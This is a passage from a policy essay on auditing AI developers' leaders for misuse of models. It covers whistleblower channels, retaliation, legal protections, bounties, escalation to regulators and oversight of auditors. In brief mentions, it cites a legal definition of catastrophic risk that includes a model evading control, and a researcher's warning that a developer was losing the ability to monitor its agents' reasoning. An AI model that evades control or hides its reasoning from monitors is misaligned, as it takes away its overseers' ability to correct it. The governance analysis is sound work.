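2. An intake officer replaces the sender's name with a code and removes identifying details. Nobody at the company learns the name, and the auditor learns it only if the sender agrees.
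3. The officer sorts tips within two working days. A tip that accuses a leader, or warns that someone may destroy evidence, goes to the lead auditor immediately.
4. The auditor compares the tip with records in external custody before anyone at the company knows about it.
5. The auditor interviews people who could confirm or contradict the tip, along with others who have no connection to it.
6. The officer updates the sender every month through an anonymous mailbox and passes on the auditor's questions.
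7. The auditor takes the matter to the independent board committee. If the tip implicates the board, or a founder who controls it, the auditor goes to the regulator instead.

The auditor could receive the reports, but an outside body can keep the channel open after the auditor's term ends. It would also separate the person who knows the sender's name from the people who meet management every week. Staff should not have to use a company device or network to report, because the company may monitor both.

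Removing the name from a report does not always hide who sent it. In the invented case, only two people know about the telephone call, so asking the chief executive about it would reveal who had talked. The auditor should instead start from evidence that could have come to light without the tip. If the custodian's log contains the session, the auditor can ask about every unapproved session that month. If the lead kept it out of the log, the auditor may be able to start from the cluster's scheduling software or building-entry records. When no such evidence exists, the auditor should ask the lead for permission before going further.

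An audit standard would also have to forbid terms like those in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, which require Apollo to involve OpenAI before listening to an employee OpenAI has not approved.

### How much one tip proves

Suppose that leaders misuse models in 1 percent of audited periods. A tip arrives in 30 percent of the periods with misuse and, because of mistakes or malice, in 1 percent of the others. These rates are invented, but they show how an auditor could reason. In 10,000 audited periods, the expected numbers would be:

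| | Misuse | No misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 30 | 99 | 129 |
| No tip | 70 | 9,801 | 9,871 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 129 periods with a tip, 30 involve misuse, so a tip raises the probability of misuse from 1 percent to about 23 percent. This justifies a search of the records but not a finding against anyone, because more than three-quarters of such tips would be wrong. Having no tip lowers the probability only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, so a company could not use a lack of complaints to claim that its leaders are honest.

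The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If leaders misused models in only 0.1 percent of periods, the same tip would raise the probability of misuse to about 3 percent. A brief search might still be worthwhile, because the auditor can check a log in an hour and the possible harm is large.

Checking the tip against other evidence can quickly change the estimated probability of misuse. Suppose the tip gives a date, and the auditor would find an unapproved session on that date in 80 percent of true cases and 5 percent of false ones. Finding one would raise the probability of misuse from 23 to 83 percent. If the auditor instead received a second tip, with the same rates as the first, the probability would rise from 23 to 90 percent, but only if the second sender had not simply heard the first person's story.

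A malicious sender could defeat this matching by attaching a false accusation to a real session. A leader could also abuse the channel by sending so many false tips that the auditor falls behind, or by accusing an internal critic. The auditor should therefore look for evidence that the sender could not have known about, and hear the accused person's explanation once the records are safe. The standard should penalise people who lie, but not those who make an honest mistake or correctly report a staged bypass order.

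### Interviews the auditor arranges

The auditor should also interview employees who haven't sent a tip, choosing them from the payroll and organisation chart rather than from a list supplied by management. Interviews should be private, away from the office if the employee prefers, and without a company lawyer present. Employees should be free to bring their own lawyer.

Auditors who choose interviewees only at random would miss a lot of misuse. Suppose 200 people work with a company's models and computing systems, and three of them know about a leader's misuse. If the auditor interviews 40 of the 200 at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is about 49 percent. If each of the three has a 50 percent chance of telling the truth when interviewed, the chance of learning about the misuse falls to about 27 percent.

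The auditor can improve these odds by interviewing everyone with privileged access and everyone who works closely with a leader, including assistants. The auditor should still interview a smaller random group, so that an invitation does not mark anyone as a suspect or an informant.

### Exit agreements and retaliation

Former employees may still depend on a company's leaders for money. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

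An auditor could read every exit agreement from the audited period, together with side letters and the rules on equity. The following terms would need correction:

- a ban on criticising the company that makes no exception for auditors and regulators
- a duty to tell the company before speaking to either
- a power to cancel or buy back equity from someone who speaks
- a clause that keeps the agreement itself secret

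Correcting the template would not help people who had already signed, so the standard should also require the company to write to former staff and release them from any term that stops them from talking to the auditor. The requirements for this review and the letter are both inferred.

The auditor should also review dismissals, because a leader who dismisses one witness also warns the others. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation.

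An auditor with access to personnel files would have a better chance of detecting retaliation. The intake body could check the company's dismissals, demotions and withdrawals of access against its own confidential list of people who raised concerns. For each match, the auditor would check when the company first recorded its stated reason for the action, and whether it had treated others as harshly for the same conduct.

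Comparing the dismissal rate among staff who raised concerns with the rate among all staff can help the auditor choose which files to read, but it cannot prove retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses 5 percent of its staff each year, and three of the 20 people who raised concerns are dismissed within a year. If the dismissals had nothing to do with the concerns, the chance of three or more would still be about 7.5 percent. To avoid exposing anonymous whistleblowers, the auditor should request the files of all dismissed staff, not just those who raised concerns.

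### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, two days after it signed the White House Accord. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally. By his account, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not tell him what he had said wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual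 property, which he denies.

Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report, she says she was given the access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it. She says she then accidentally opened a confidential email on her phone and told the executive soon afterwards.

OpenAI explained why it had fired the three researchers in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising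 concerns. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private. UA.News reports that OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from public statements, but an auditor might be able to by reading the policies, Korbak's messages to METR and the investigation file, and by checking whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others. The standard could also make such disputes rarer by requiring each developer to give staff a written list of what they may tell an outside assessor. Employees would then know what they could safely share, and the company could cite a specific rule if someone broke it.

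None of the three accused a leader of misusing a model. Their dismissal still matters for an audit of leaders because an engineer with evidence against the chief executive would take a greater risk than Korbak, whose job included talking to METR.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the same time. He had led the writing of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on severe risks. He had also overseen its safety reports on 12 frontier launches. In an essay quoted by thezvi, Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted companies to use such expertise, and to develop new science before building much more capable systems. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam replied that the core of this criticism was "substantial and correct",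 and that every organisation needed to improve its practices.

Robinson criticized safety culture and did not allege misuse by leaders. A public resignation can draw attention to a general problem, but it often gives an auditor little to check. The auditor should therefore offer a private interview to everyone who leaves a post with privileged access or safety duties, and ask whether any leader ever told them to skip a control.

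### What the law protects

California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority over them. It also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

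Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that this definition excludes a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, however large it is. On that reading, it excludes such crimes when a chief executive directs an obedient model to commit them.

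An employee could still report the chief executive's crime as an ordinary violation of the law. But if the order for an unlogged session broke only an internal rule, the employee would usually have no protection. SB 53, however, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If a developer committed in its framework to logging every privileged session, including those of executives, an order to bypass logging could lead to a violation that any employee may report. A developer could therefore extend legal protection to its staff by adding one sentence to its framework, though no court has tested this inference.

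SB 53 also requires these large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the sender every month and give its officers and directors a summary at least every quarter. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company need not send the summary to an officer or director whom the report accuses, but a loyal colleague could still pass the report on to them. Employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. As the Institute for Law and AI points out, an employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them.

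The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which would not deter a large developer. Employees can also sue for damages, and that may be a stronger deterrent.

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a federal bill, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect those who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Successful claimants would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced it, had tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs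 Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive protects employees, former staff and contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. But the AI Act largely exempts research and development on models before they reach the market, so a leader's private use of an unreleased model might not breach the Act.

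The table applies the three sets of rules to disclosures about leaders. Its entries are readings of the texts, not court decisions.

| Disclosure | California | Federal bill, if passed | EU rules on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader used a model to commit a crime | Protected if an employee tells the authorities | Protected if the crime is federal | Outside, unless it also breaches the AI Act |
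| A leader ordered an unlogged session against company rules | Outside, unless it breaches the published safety framework or another law | Outside, unless it involves a federal violation or a substantial and specific danger | Outside, unless it also breaches the AI Act |
| A leader had a secret loyalty put into a model | Outside, unless it breaches a law or framework or creates a catastrophic risk | Protected if the company fails to address a substantial and specific danger | Protected if it breaches the Act's rules on systemic risk |
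| A contractor reports any of these | Outside | Same protection as for an employee | Same protection as for an employee |

The laws also may not protect whistleblowers who report to an outside auditor, which affects every step of the proposed channel. California's list of protected recipients includes public authorities and certain people inside the company, but not a private outside auditor, and the federal bill has a similar list. An auditor hired by the company might count as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, but an auditor appointed by a regulator probably would not, so whistleblowers could face more risk when they talk to the more independent auditor.

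The EU Directive offers a way round this by allowing outside parties, explicitly including auditors, to run a company's reporting channel. American law could add accredited auditors to its lists. Until it does, the audit contract should forbid retaliation against anyone who speaks to the auditor and give employees the right to enforce that promise themselves. The intake officer should also tell each sender which authorities they can report to with legal protection.

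### Paying for information

Brundage and colleagues propose bounties at AAL-4 for people who disclose computing power a company has not accounted for. An auditor can easily verify such a disclosure by looking for the chips. A bounty for exposing leadership misuse would extend their proposal to reports of spoken orders and hidden purposes, which are much harder to confirm.

The bounty would have to be large to persuade someone who would otherwise stay silent. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in equity, about the amount Kokotajlo risked, and sees a 30 percent chance of losing it after sending a tip. The expected loss is $600,000. If the auditor had a 40 percent chance of confirming the tip, the bounty would have to be $1.5 million just to cover that loss. The SEC can pay whistleblowers from the penalties it collects, but the White House Accord carries no penalties, so an AI bounty would need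 other funding, such as a levy on developers.

ACFE's figures offer only modest support for rewards, which 14% of the organisations in its survey had. The median loss was $100,000 at these organisations and $108,000 at the others, the smallest difference for any of the 18 controls in the survey. Frauds ended sooner where rewards existed, after a median of 8 months instead of 12. These comparisons do not show that rewards caused either difference, since organisations that offer them may also have better controls.

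Bounties could also attract more false tips. In the earlier example, suppose a bounty doubled the share of true cases that produced a tip, from 30 to 60 percent, but tripled the share of false alarms, from 1 to 3 percent. The auditor would learn of twice as many real cases, but the total number of tips would rise from 129 to 357, and the chance that any given tip was right would fall from 23 to 17 percent. This might be worthwhile if the auditor could check most tips quickly against the custodian's records, but not if each tip required weeks of interviews.

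Insurance against retaliation may be a better first step. A fund could replace the engineer's equity if the company took it away after a tip made in good faith. At the rates above, this would cost the fund $600,000 on average, the same as the bounty, but the engineer's payment would not depend on the auditor confirming the tip. Insurance would also give people less reason to invent misconduct, although someone who expected to lose their job might send a weak tip to qualify for it.

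If a standard does include bounties, it has to specify whether people who took part in the misuse can be paid. The infrastructure lead may be the only witness besides the chief executive, so excluding everyone who obeyed an order could leave nobody to claim the reward. Paying them without limits could tempt someone to help with the misuse and report it later. One compromise would be to pay the lead only for reporting within 30 days of the order, and to pay nothing to anyone who planned the misuse.

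## Reporting findings and overseeing the auditor

Auditors usually let a company check a draft report for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, and to send the full, unredacted report to the board and the company's executives. This is sensible for most findings, because executives can fix a weak filter or an incomplete inventory faster than anyone else. But if a finding is about the chief executive, the draft warns them of it before the report is final.

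In the invented case, the draft might mention an unapproved five-hour session on the research cluster. A chief executive who read this could agree on a story with the infrastructure lead, try to work out who had talked, claim legal privilege over the transcript, or tell friendly directors that the auditor was incompetent. External custody would protect the log from the chief executive but would not protect the witnesses.

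### A separate path for findings about leaders

The path below is inferred, though its last two steps adapt a rule in American securities law.

1. In every audit, the auditor opens a separate leadership file for any evidence that a leader misused a model or gave a bypass order. Executives see neither the file nor its drafts.
2. The auditor makes sure that the relevant records are in external custody and interviews witnesses.
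3. The lead auditor gives the file to the independent directors on the board committee, at a meeting without executives or company lawyers.
4. The committee has ten working days to respond, for example by suspending the leader's access and hiring outside investigators.
5. Within one more working day, the committee tells a regulator what the auditor found and what it has done about it, and sends the auditor a copy.
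6. If the auditor receives no copy in that time, the auditor sends the file to the regulator on the next working day.

The auditor should open the file even when there is nothing to put in it, because otherwise a leader who learned that it existed would know the auditor suspected something. A delay in publishing the conclusion about leaders could also warn them, so the auditor should publish it on a fixed date every year, perhaps 90 days after the main report. Company lawyers should not attend the meeting because the head of the legal department usually reports to the chief executive.

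The committee can deal with minor matters itself, such as a missing second approval for a session with a documented purpose. A bypass order, or a session whose stated purpose was false, should go to the regulator even if the committee acts quickly. Otherwise the committee might settle the matter quietly and leave the leader in charge. The auditor should skip the committee if its members may be involved, if the accused founder controls the board, or if waiting could endanger lives.

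A US developer's auditor may have no suitable regulator to notify, since the White House Accord gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. The audit contract could name a recipient, such as a state attorney general, but could not oblige that official to act.

### The precedent in section 10A

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It requires companies, and if necessary their auditors, to tell the SEC about certain illegal acts that an auditor comes across. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the office that audits the federal government for Congress, describes the procedure:

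1. An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act informs the appropriate level of management as soon as possible, and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows about it.
2. The auditor reports directly to the board if three conditions hold: the likely illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would probably lead the auditor to resign or depart from a standard opinion.
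3. The board must inform the SEC within one business day and send the auditor a copy of its notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send the SEC the report within one more business day.

If the board received the report on a Monday, the SEC would have to hear about it by Wednesday. The earlier steps have no fixed time limit. The U.S. Code (2019) requires only that the auditor report to the board "as soon as practicable". An auditor who resigns must still follow the procedure, so a board cannot avoid notice to the SEC by forcing the auditor to resign.

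An AI standard could borrow section 10A's short deadlines and its rule on resignation. It would have to change the order of reporting, because under section 10A the auditor usually tells management first. It would also need a different trigger for reporting, since an unrecorded session may have no effect on the financial statements.

Section 10A reports have been rare. The SEC had received six by mid-December 1999 and 29 by mid-May 2003, an average of about four a year. Of the 29 companies, the SEC had taken action against eight and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem.

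The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, told GAO that most companies act in time once an auditor raises a problem, so the matter never reaches the SEC. If so, section 10A works mainly through the threat of a report. But some auditors seem not to have reported when they should have. By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, and most of the auditors in the six settled cases accepted suspensions of one to ten years. John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

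Auditors also can't report what they haven't noticed. The study for COSO found about 35 companies a year with alleged accounting fraud, and nearly all had received clean opinions. The periods only partly overlap, but the gap suggests that poor detection limited the number of reports at least as much as reluctance did.

Section 10A reports are not public, so the evidence on recent use is indirect. In December 2024, the SEC's *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* estimated the reporting rule's total paperwork at five hours a year, down from ten in a 2014 SEC notice. These estimates do not come from a survey, but they suggest that companies hardly ever send these reports.

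Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, a similar rule might produce no notices for years. That could mean that leaders were honest, that auditors missed something, or that boards and auditors settled matters privately. An oversight body could find out which only by reading the leadership files, including those that never led to a notice.

### What the report should state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The table adds what a reader would need to judge a conclusion about leaders. Its examples are invented.

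| Item | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | "This was an AAL-2 audit, which assumes that the company did not actively deceive us." | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
| Refused access | "The company withheld the research cluster's records for March." | Borrowed from financial auditing |
| Tests run | "Staff refused all 20 staged orders. The true compliance rate could still be as high as 14 percent." | Inferred |
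| Unresolved tips | "We could neither confirm nor rule out two tips." | Inferred |
| End of validity | "This conclusion lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the company changes the gateway." | Lapse conditions proposed by Brundage and colleagues; fixed date inferred |

Publishing a count of unresolved tips could alert a leader who thought nobody knew. The committee and the regulator should therefore receive the full count, while the public version should omit tips about leaders until the auditor has secured the evidence. The auditor must not publish a clean conclusion in the meantime. If a credible tip is still open on the fixed publication date, the auditor should write that no conclusion is possible yet. This may also alert the leader, but the auditor will have had three extra months to collect records and interview witnesses.

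Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. For a conclusion about leaders, suitable events would include a leader gaining access to a new model, a change to the gateway, a gap in the custodian's records, and a new chief executive.

Someone other than the company should be able to announce a lapse, since a leader could delay the announcement. The custodian would notice a gap in the records, and could detect a change to the gateway if the gateway regularly sent a trustworthy hash of its own program. The custodian could then mark the conclusion as lapsed on a public register. Neither check would detect a new model on a separate cluster, so the conclusion also needs a fixed end date. Six months would be safer than a year if research speeds up as much as Stix and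 colleagues suppose.

### The accused leader's reply

The chief executive in the invented case may be innocent. The board's chair may have approved the session because the company was investigating a leak and wanted few people to know. If only a form is missing, an auditor who sends the file to a regulator without asking first could ruin the executive's career.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. British public inquiries use a similar procedure, in which the chair must warn a person of any significant criticism and give them a reasonable opportunity to respond before publishing it. An audit of leaders could use this procedure as follows, though the details are inferred.

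Once the records are safe and the auditor has interviewed the main witnesses, the auditor gives the leader a written summary of the evidence, without anything that would identify a source. The leader has five working days to reply and may bring a personal lawyer. These five days count toward the committee's ten, so a slow reply cannot delay the notice to the regulator. If the auditor discovers that the leader has threatened a witness, the auditor can send the notice at once.

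The leader can reply with factual corrections and documents but cannot edit the text. The auditor attaches the reply in full, up to a set length, and records every change made because of it, with the reason. The committee and the regulator can then see whether the auditor corrected an error or gave in to pressure. The public version should not name the leader until the committee, a regulator or a court has reached a decision, unless the public needs the name to protect itself.

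Some evidence will reveal its source however carefully the auditor words the summary. If only the infrastructure lead heard the telephone call, the auditor may have to leave the call out and ask the leader only about the unapproved session. In that case, the auditor should not rely on the call in the finding, because the leader has had no chance to dispute it.

### Whether directors would be liable for ignoring a finding

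According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Trump administration's AI task force, suggested in a CNBC interview on 12 October 2026 that independent auditors could report their findings to company boards. The government could still check on the companies itself and take action against them. He would rely partly on existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws to hold developers accountable. This approach would work much better if directors who ignored a finding risked their own money.

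Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the main precedent is a court decision called *Caremark*. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting. They can be personally liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. This applies even if the company has exempted them from liability for carelessness.

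A leadership file would make the second kind of failure easier to prove, because directors who had received it could hardly claim they knew nothing. But the court held that directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. A committee that discussed the file, asked the chief executive for an explanation and accepted a poor one would probably not be liable. The law firm Akerman notes that board records can hurt or help a company in court, so minutes of even a brief discussion could help the directors.

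Shareholders usually bring such claims on behalf of the company and have to show that it suffered harm. A chief executive who used a model to gain political influence might harm many people while making the company richer. Delaware law also doesn't cover every developer. SpaceX, for example, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

Directors also have a legal incentive to prefer clean reports. Under the reliance doctrine, they may rely in good faith on outside experts, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. A clean audit therefore gives them some protection, while one that finds misconduct gives them a duty to act and could expose them to a lawsuit. Some directors may prefer an auditor who examines very little, which is another reason for someone outside the company to set the audit's scope.

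Directors are therefore personally liable under existing law, but that liability is too weak to rely on. A specific duty would be easier to enforce. If the law required the committee to notify a regulator within 11 working days and fined each director who let the deadline pass, nobody would have to prove bad faith. The regulator would need only the dates when the committee received the file and gave notice.

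### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

An auditor can be incompetent, lazy or corrupt, and the companies and officials who read the report usually cannot tell. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires firms that audit listed companies to register with the PCAOB, which sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. The SEC oversees the PCAOB.

Mondaq's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, two lawyers' account of a 2026 event with a board member, describes the board's inspections of audit firms. One part of an inspection covers the whole firm, including its leadership, its independence, and how it chooses clients and pays partners. Inspectors regard pay as part of a firm's culture because it influences partners' decisions on every audit.

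In the other part, inspectors examine individual audits in detail, 50 to 60 a year at the four largest firms and about 30 at smaller ones. They choose audits by risk, for example if the client made a complicated acquisition or is in a struggling industry. The number of negative findings has fallen since the pandemic, but audits of internal controls remain the most difficult area. This is discouraging for AI auditing, because checking who can use a model is also an audit of internal controls.

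The PCAOB sends its findings to the audit firm, and no rule requires anyone to pass them on to the client's board. The two lawyers advise directors to ask their auditor every year whether inspectors have reviewed the company's audit. An AI standard should not depend on directors remembering to ask, so the oversight body could send its findings directly to the committee that relies on the auditor.

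The PCAOB is also still working out how to inspect audits that relied on AI. A similar body overseeing auditors of AI companies would face this problem from the start, since researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident already had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents.

The PCAOB's own position is not entirely secure. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that part. By mid-2026, officials had postponed a new quality-control standard for audit firms, QC 1000, and the two lawyers expected another delay.

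### An AI counterpart

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit, similar to the PCAOB, that would oversee AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also want the AI evaluation field to create an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A firm might then qualify to audit access controls but not to search a model for secret loyalties. In the meantime, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could fund public assessments of how good existing audits are.

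An AI oversight body could inspect every audit of a frontier developer, whereas the PCAOB inspects only a sample, because only six companies signed the Accord and thousands are listed in the US. It could also inspect an audit in progress, when there was still time to interview a witness the auditor had overlooked.

Signed opinions would make individual auditors accountable. When a report carries only the firm's name, an auditor who hid a finding can move to another firm and keep auditing. The lead auditor's signature would let the oversight body withdraw that person's accreditation wherever they work. The signature should cover a statement that nobody at the developer changed the leadership file, so that signing a false statement would itself be grounds for discipline.

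A second team should also repeat part of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment, but a random sample is a weak check on a single suppressed finding. If the second team repeats 20 percent of the tests, an auditor who falsified five of them has about a 33 percent chance of escaping notice (0.8^5), and one who falsified only the test that mattered has an 80 percent chance. The second team should therefore always repeat the part of the audit that covers leaders. It would get the list of leaders' sessions directly from the custodian, compare it with the leadership file and ask about any session the first team had not explained.

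Two people in the audit business criticised the Accord in November 2026 for leaving out rules on auditors. Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helped to design the controls it later examines, and warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work.

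The other critic is Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN. In his commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he calls for rules for auditors. He argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless competitors from undercutting auditors who do the work properly.

Both have a commercial interest in such rules. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the rules would put unaccredited rivals at a disadvantage. These could include small non-profits such as METR, whose staff know much more about frontier models than most accounting or security firms do. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. Her criticism of the Accord is correct and easy to check against its one page of text.

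Accreditation with separate endorsements would reduce the risk that established firms shut out the specialists. The oversight body should also keep current auditors in a minority on the panel that decides who qualifies.

### An auditor who leaks or abuses access

An auditor of leaders would know which people can access the most dangerous models, what the chief executive has asked those models and which employees have complained. A dishonest auditor could sell this information, trade on it or use it to blackmail the chief executive. A careless one might mention it to a friend at a rival company.

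The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each of 12 auditors had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 percent. If only three auditors could read the leadership file, the chance of a leak from it would be about 3 percent. The oversight body should also hold the records of what auditors open, for the same reason that an outside custodian should hold the developer's records.

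Overly strict confidentiality rules can stop an auditor from reporting at all. A leader who wanted to silence an auditor could claim that a report to the regulator was a leak and sue. Section 10A protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what such a report says. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. An AI standard should list who may receive an auditor's findings, protect disclosures to them and punish disclosures to anyone else.

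### A government that uses the audit to gain control

A government could use an audit against a developer's leaders even if it had not appointed the auditor, because any findings that reach a regulator give officials information about those leaders and possibly a reason to remove them. If the government also accredits auditors, it can exclude people whose views it dislikes.

Both concerns are relevant in the United States. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the administration's AI task force, which had 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Intelligence agencies have legitimate reasons to worry about AI, but they might also want to use a developer's unreleased models.

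Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026) that, before the Accord, Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to assess AI models because of those groups' ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development, and these ties had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. This shows that officials already judge assessors partly by their politics, although it is not evidence that the government has misused an audit. The Accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its recommendations into law.

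Copying the PCAOB would not solve the problem. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, and in 2021, a few months after a change of president, it removed the chair. An AI oversight body would need members with fixed terms whom a new administration could not dismiss without cause.

Restricting what the notice contains can also limit what a government learns. The notice should contain the finding, the supporting evidence and the leader's reply, but not the whole access log or the names of witnesses. Officials should need a court order to get transcripts. The auditor should send each notice to a second recipient, such as a state regulator, so that a federal official working with the leader could not suppress it. These safeguards would do little against a government that ignored the courts.

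### A clean report that gives false comfort

A clean report can do harm even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose leaders misuse models in 1 percent of audited periods, and an audit detects half of these cases and never accuses an innocent leader. A clean report then lowers the probability of misuse from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. This reduction is useful, but a headline saying that an auditor had "cleared" the company's leaders would suggest a much larger one.

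The report may also make other people less watchful. Suppose that, without an audit, directors, staff and journalists together would discover 60 percent of cases, leaving 40 percent hidden. Suppose also that the auditor would miss half of all cases. If the others stayed as alert once the audit began, and their discoveries were independent of the auditor's, only 20 percent would stay hidden (0.5 × 0.4). If they relaxed and discovered only 20 percent, 40 percent would stay hidden (0.5 × 0.8), the same share as without the expensive audit.

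No one knows how much people relax after a clean report. The reliance doctrine gives directors a legal reason to relax, and an engineer who sees something odd may assume that the auditor has already looked into it. Of the three dangers, this complacency seems the most likely because it doesn't require bad intentions. Abuse by a government is probably less likely but could do more damage, since it could give officials the same illegitimate power that the audit is meant to keep from company leaders.

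A few rules could make readers less likely to take false comfort from an audit report. The auditor should describe what the tests found, for example that every privileged session in the custodian's log had an independent approver, rather than claim that no leader misused a model. The developer should not be allowed to quote the conclusion without its assurance level, exclusions and end date, or to use it as a website badge. When the report is published, the auditor should also write to all staff to explain what the audit could have missed and how to send a tip.
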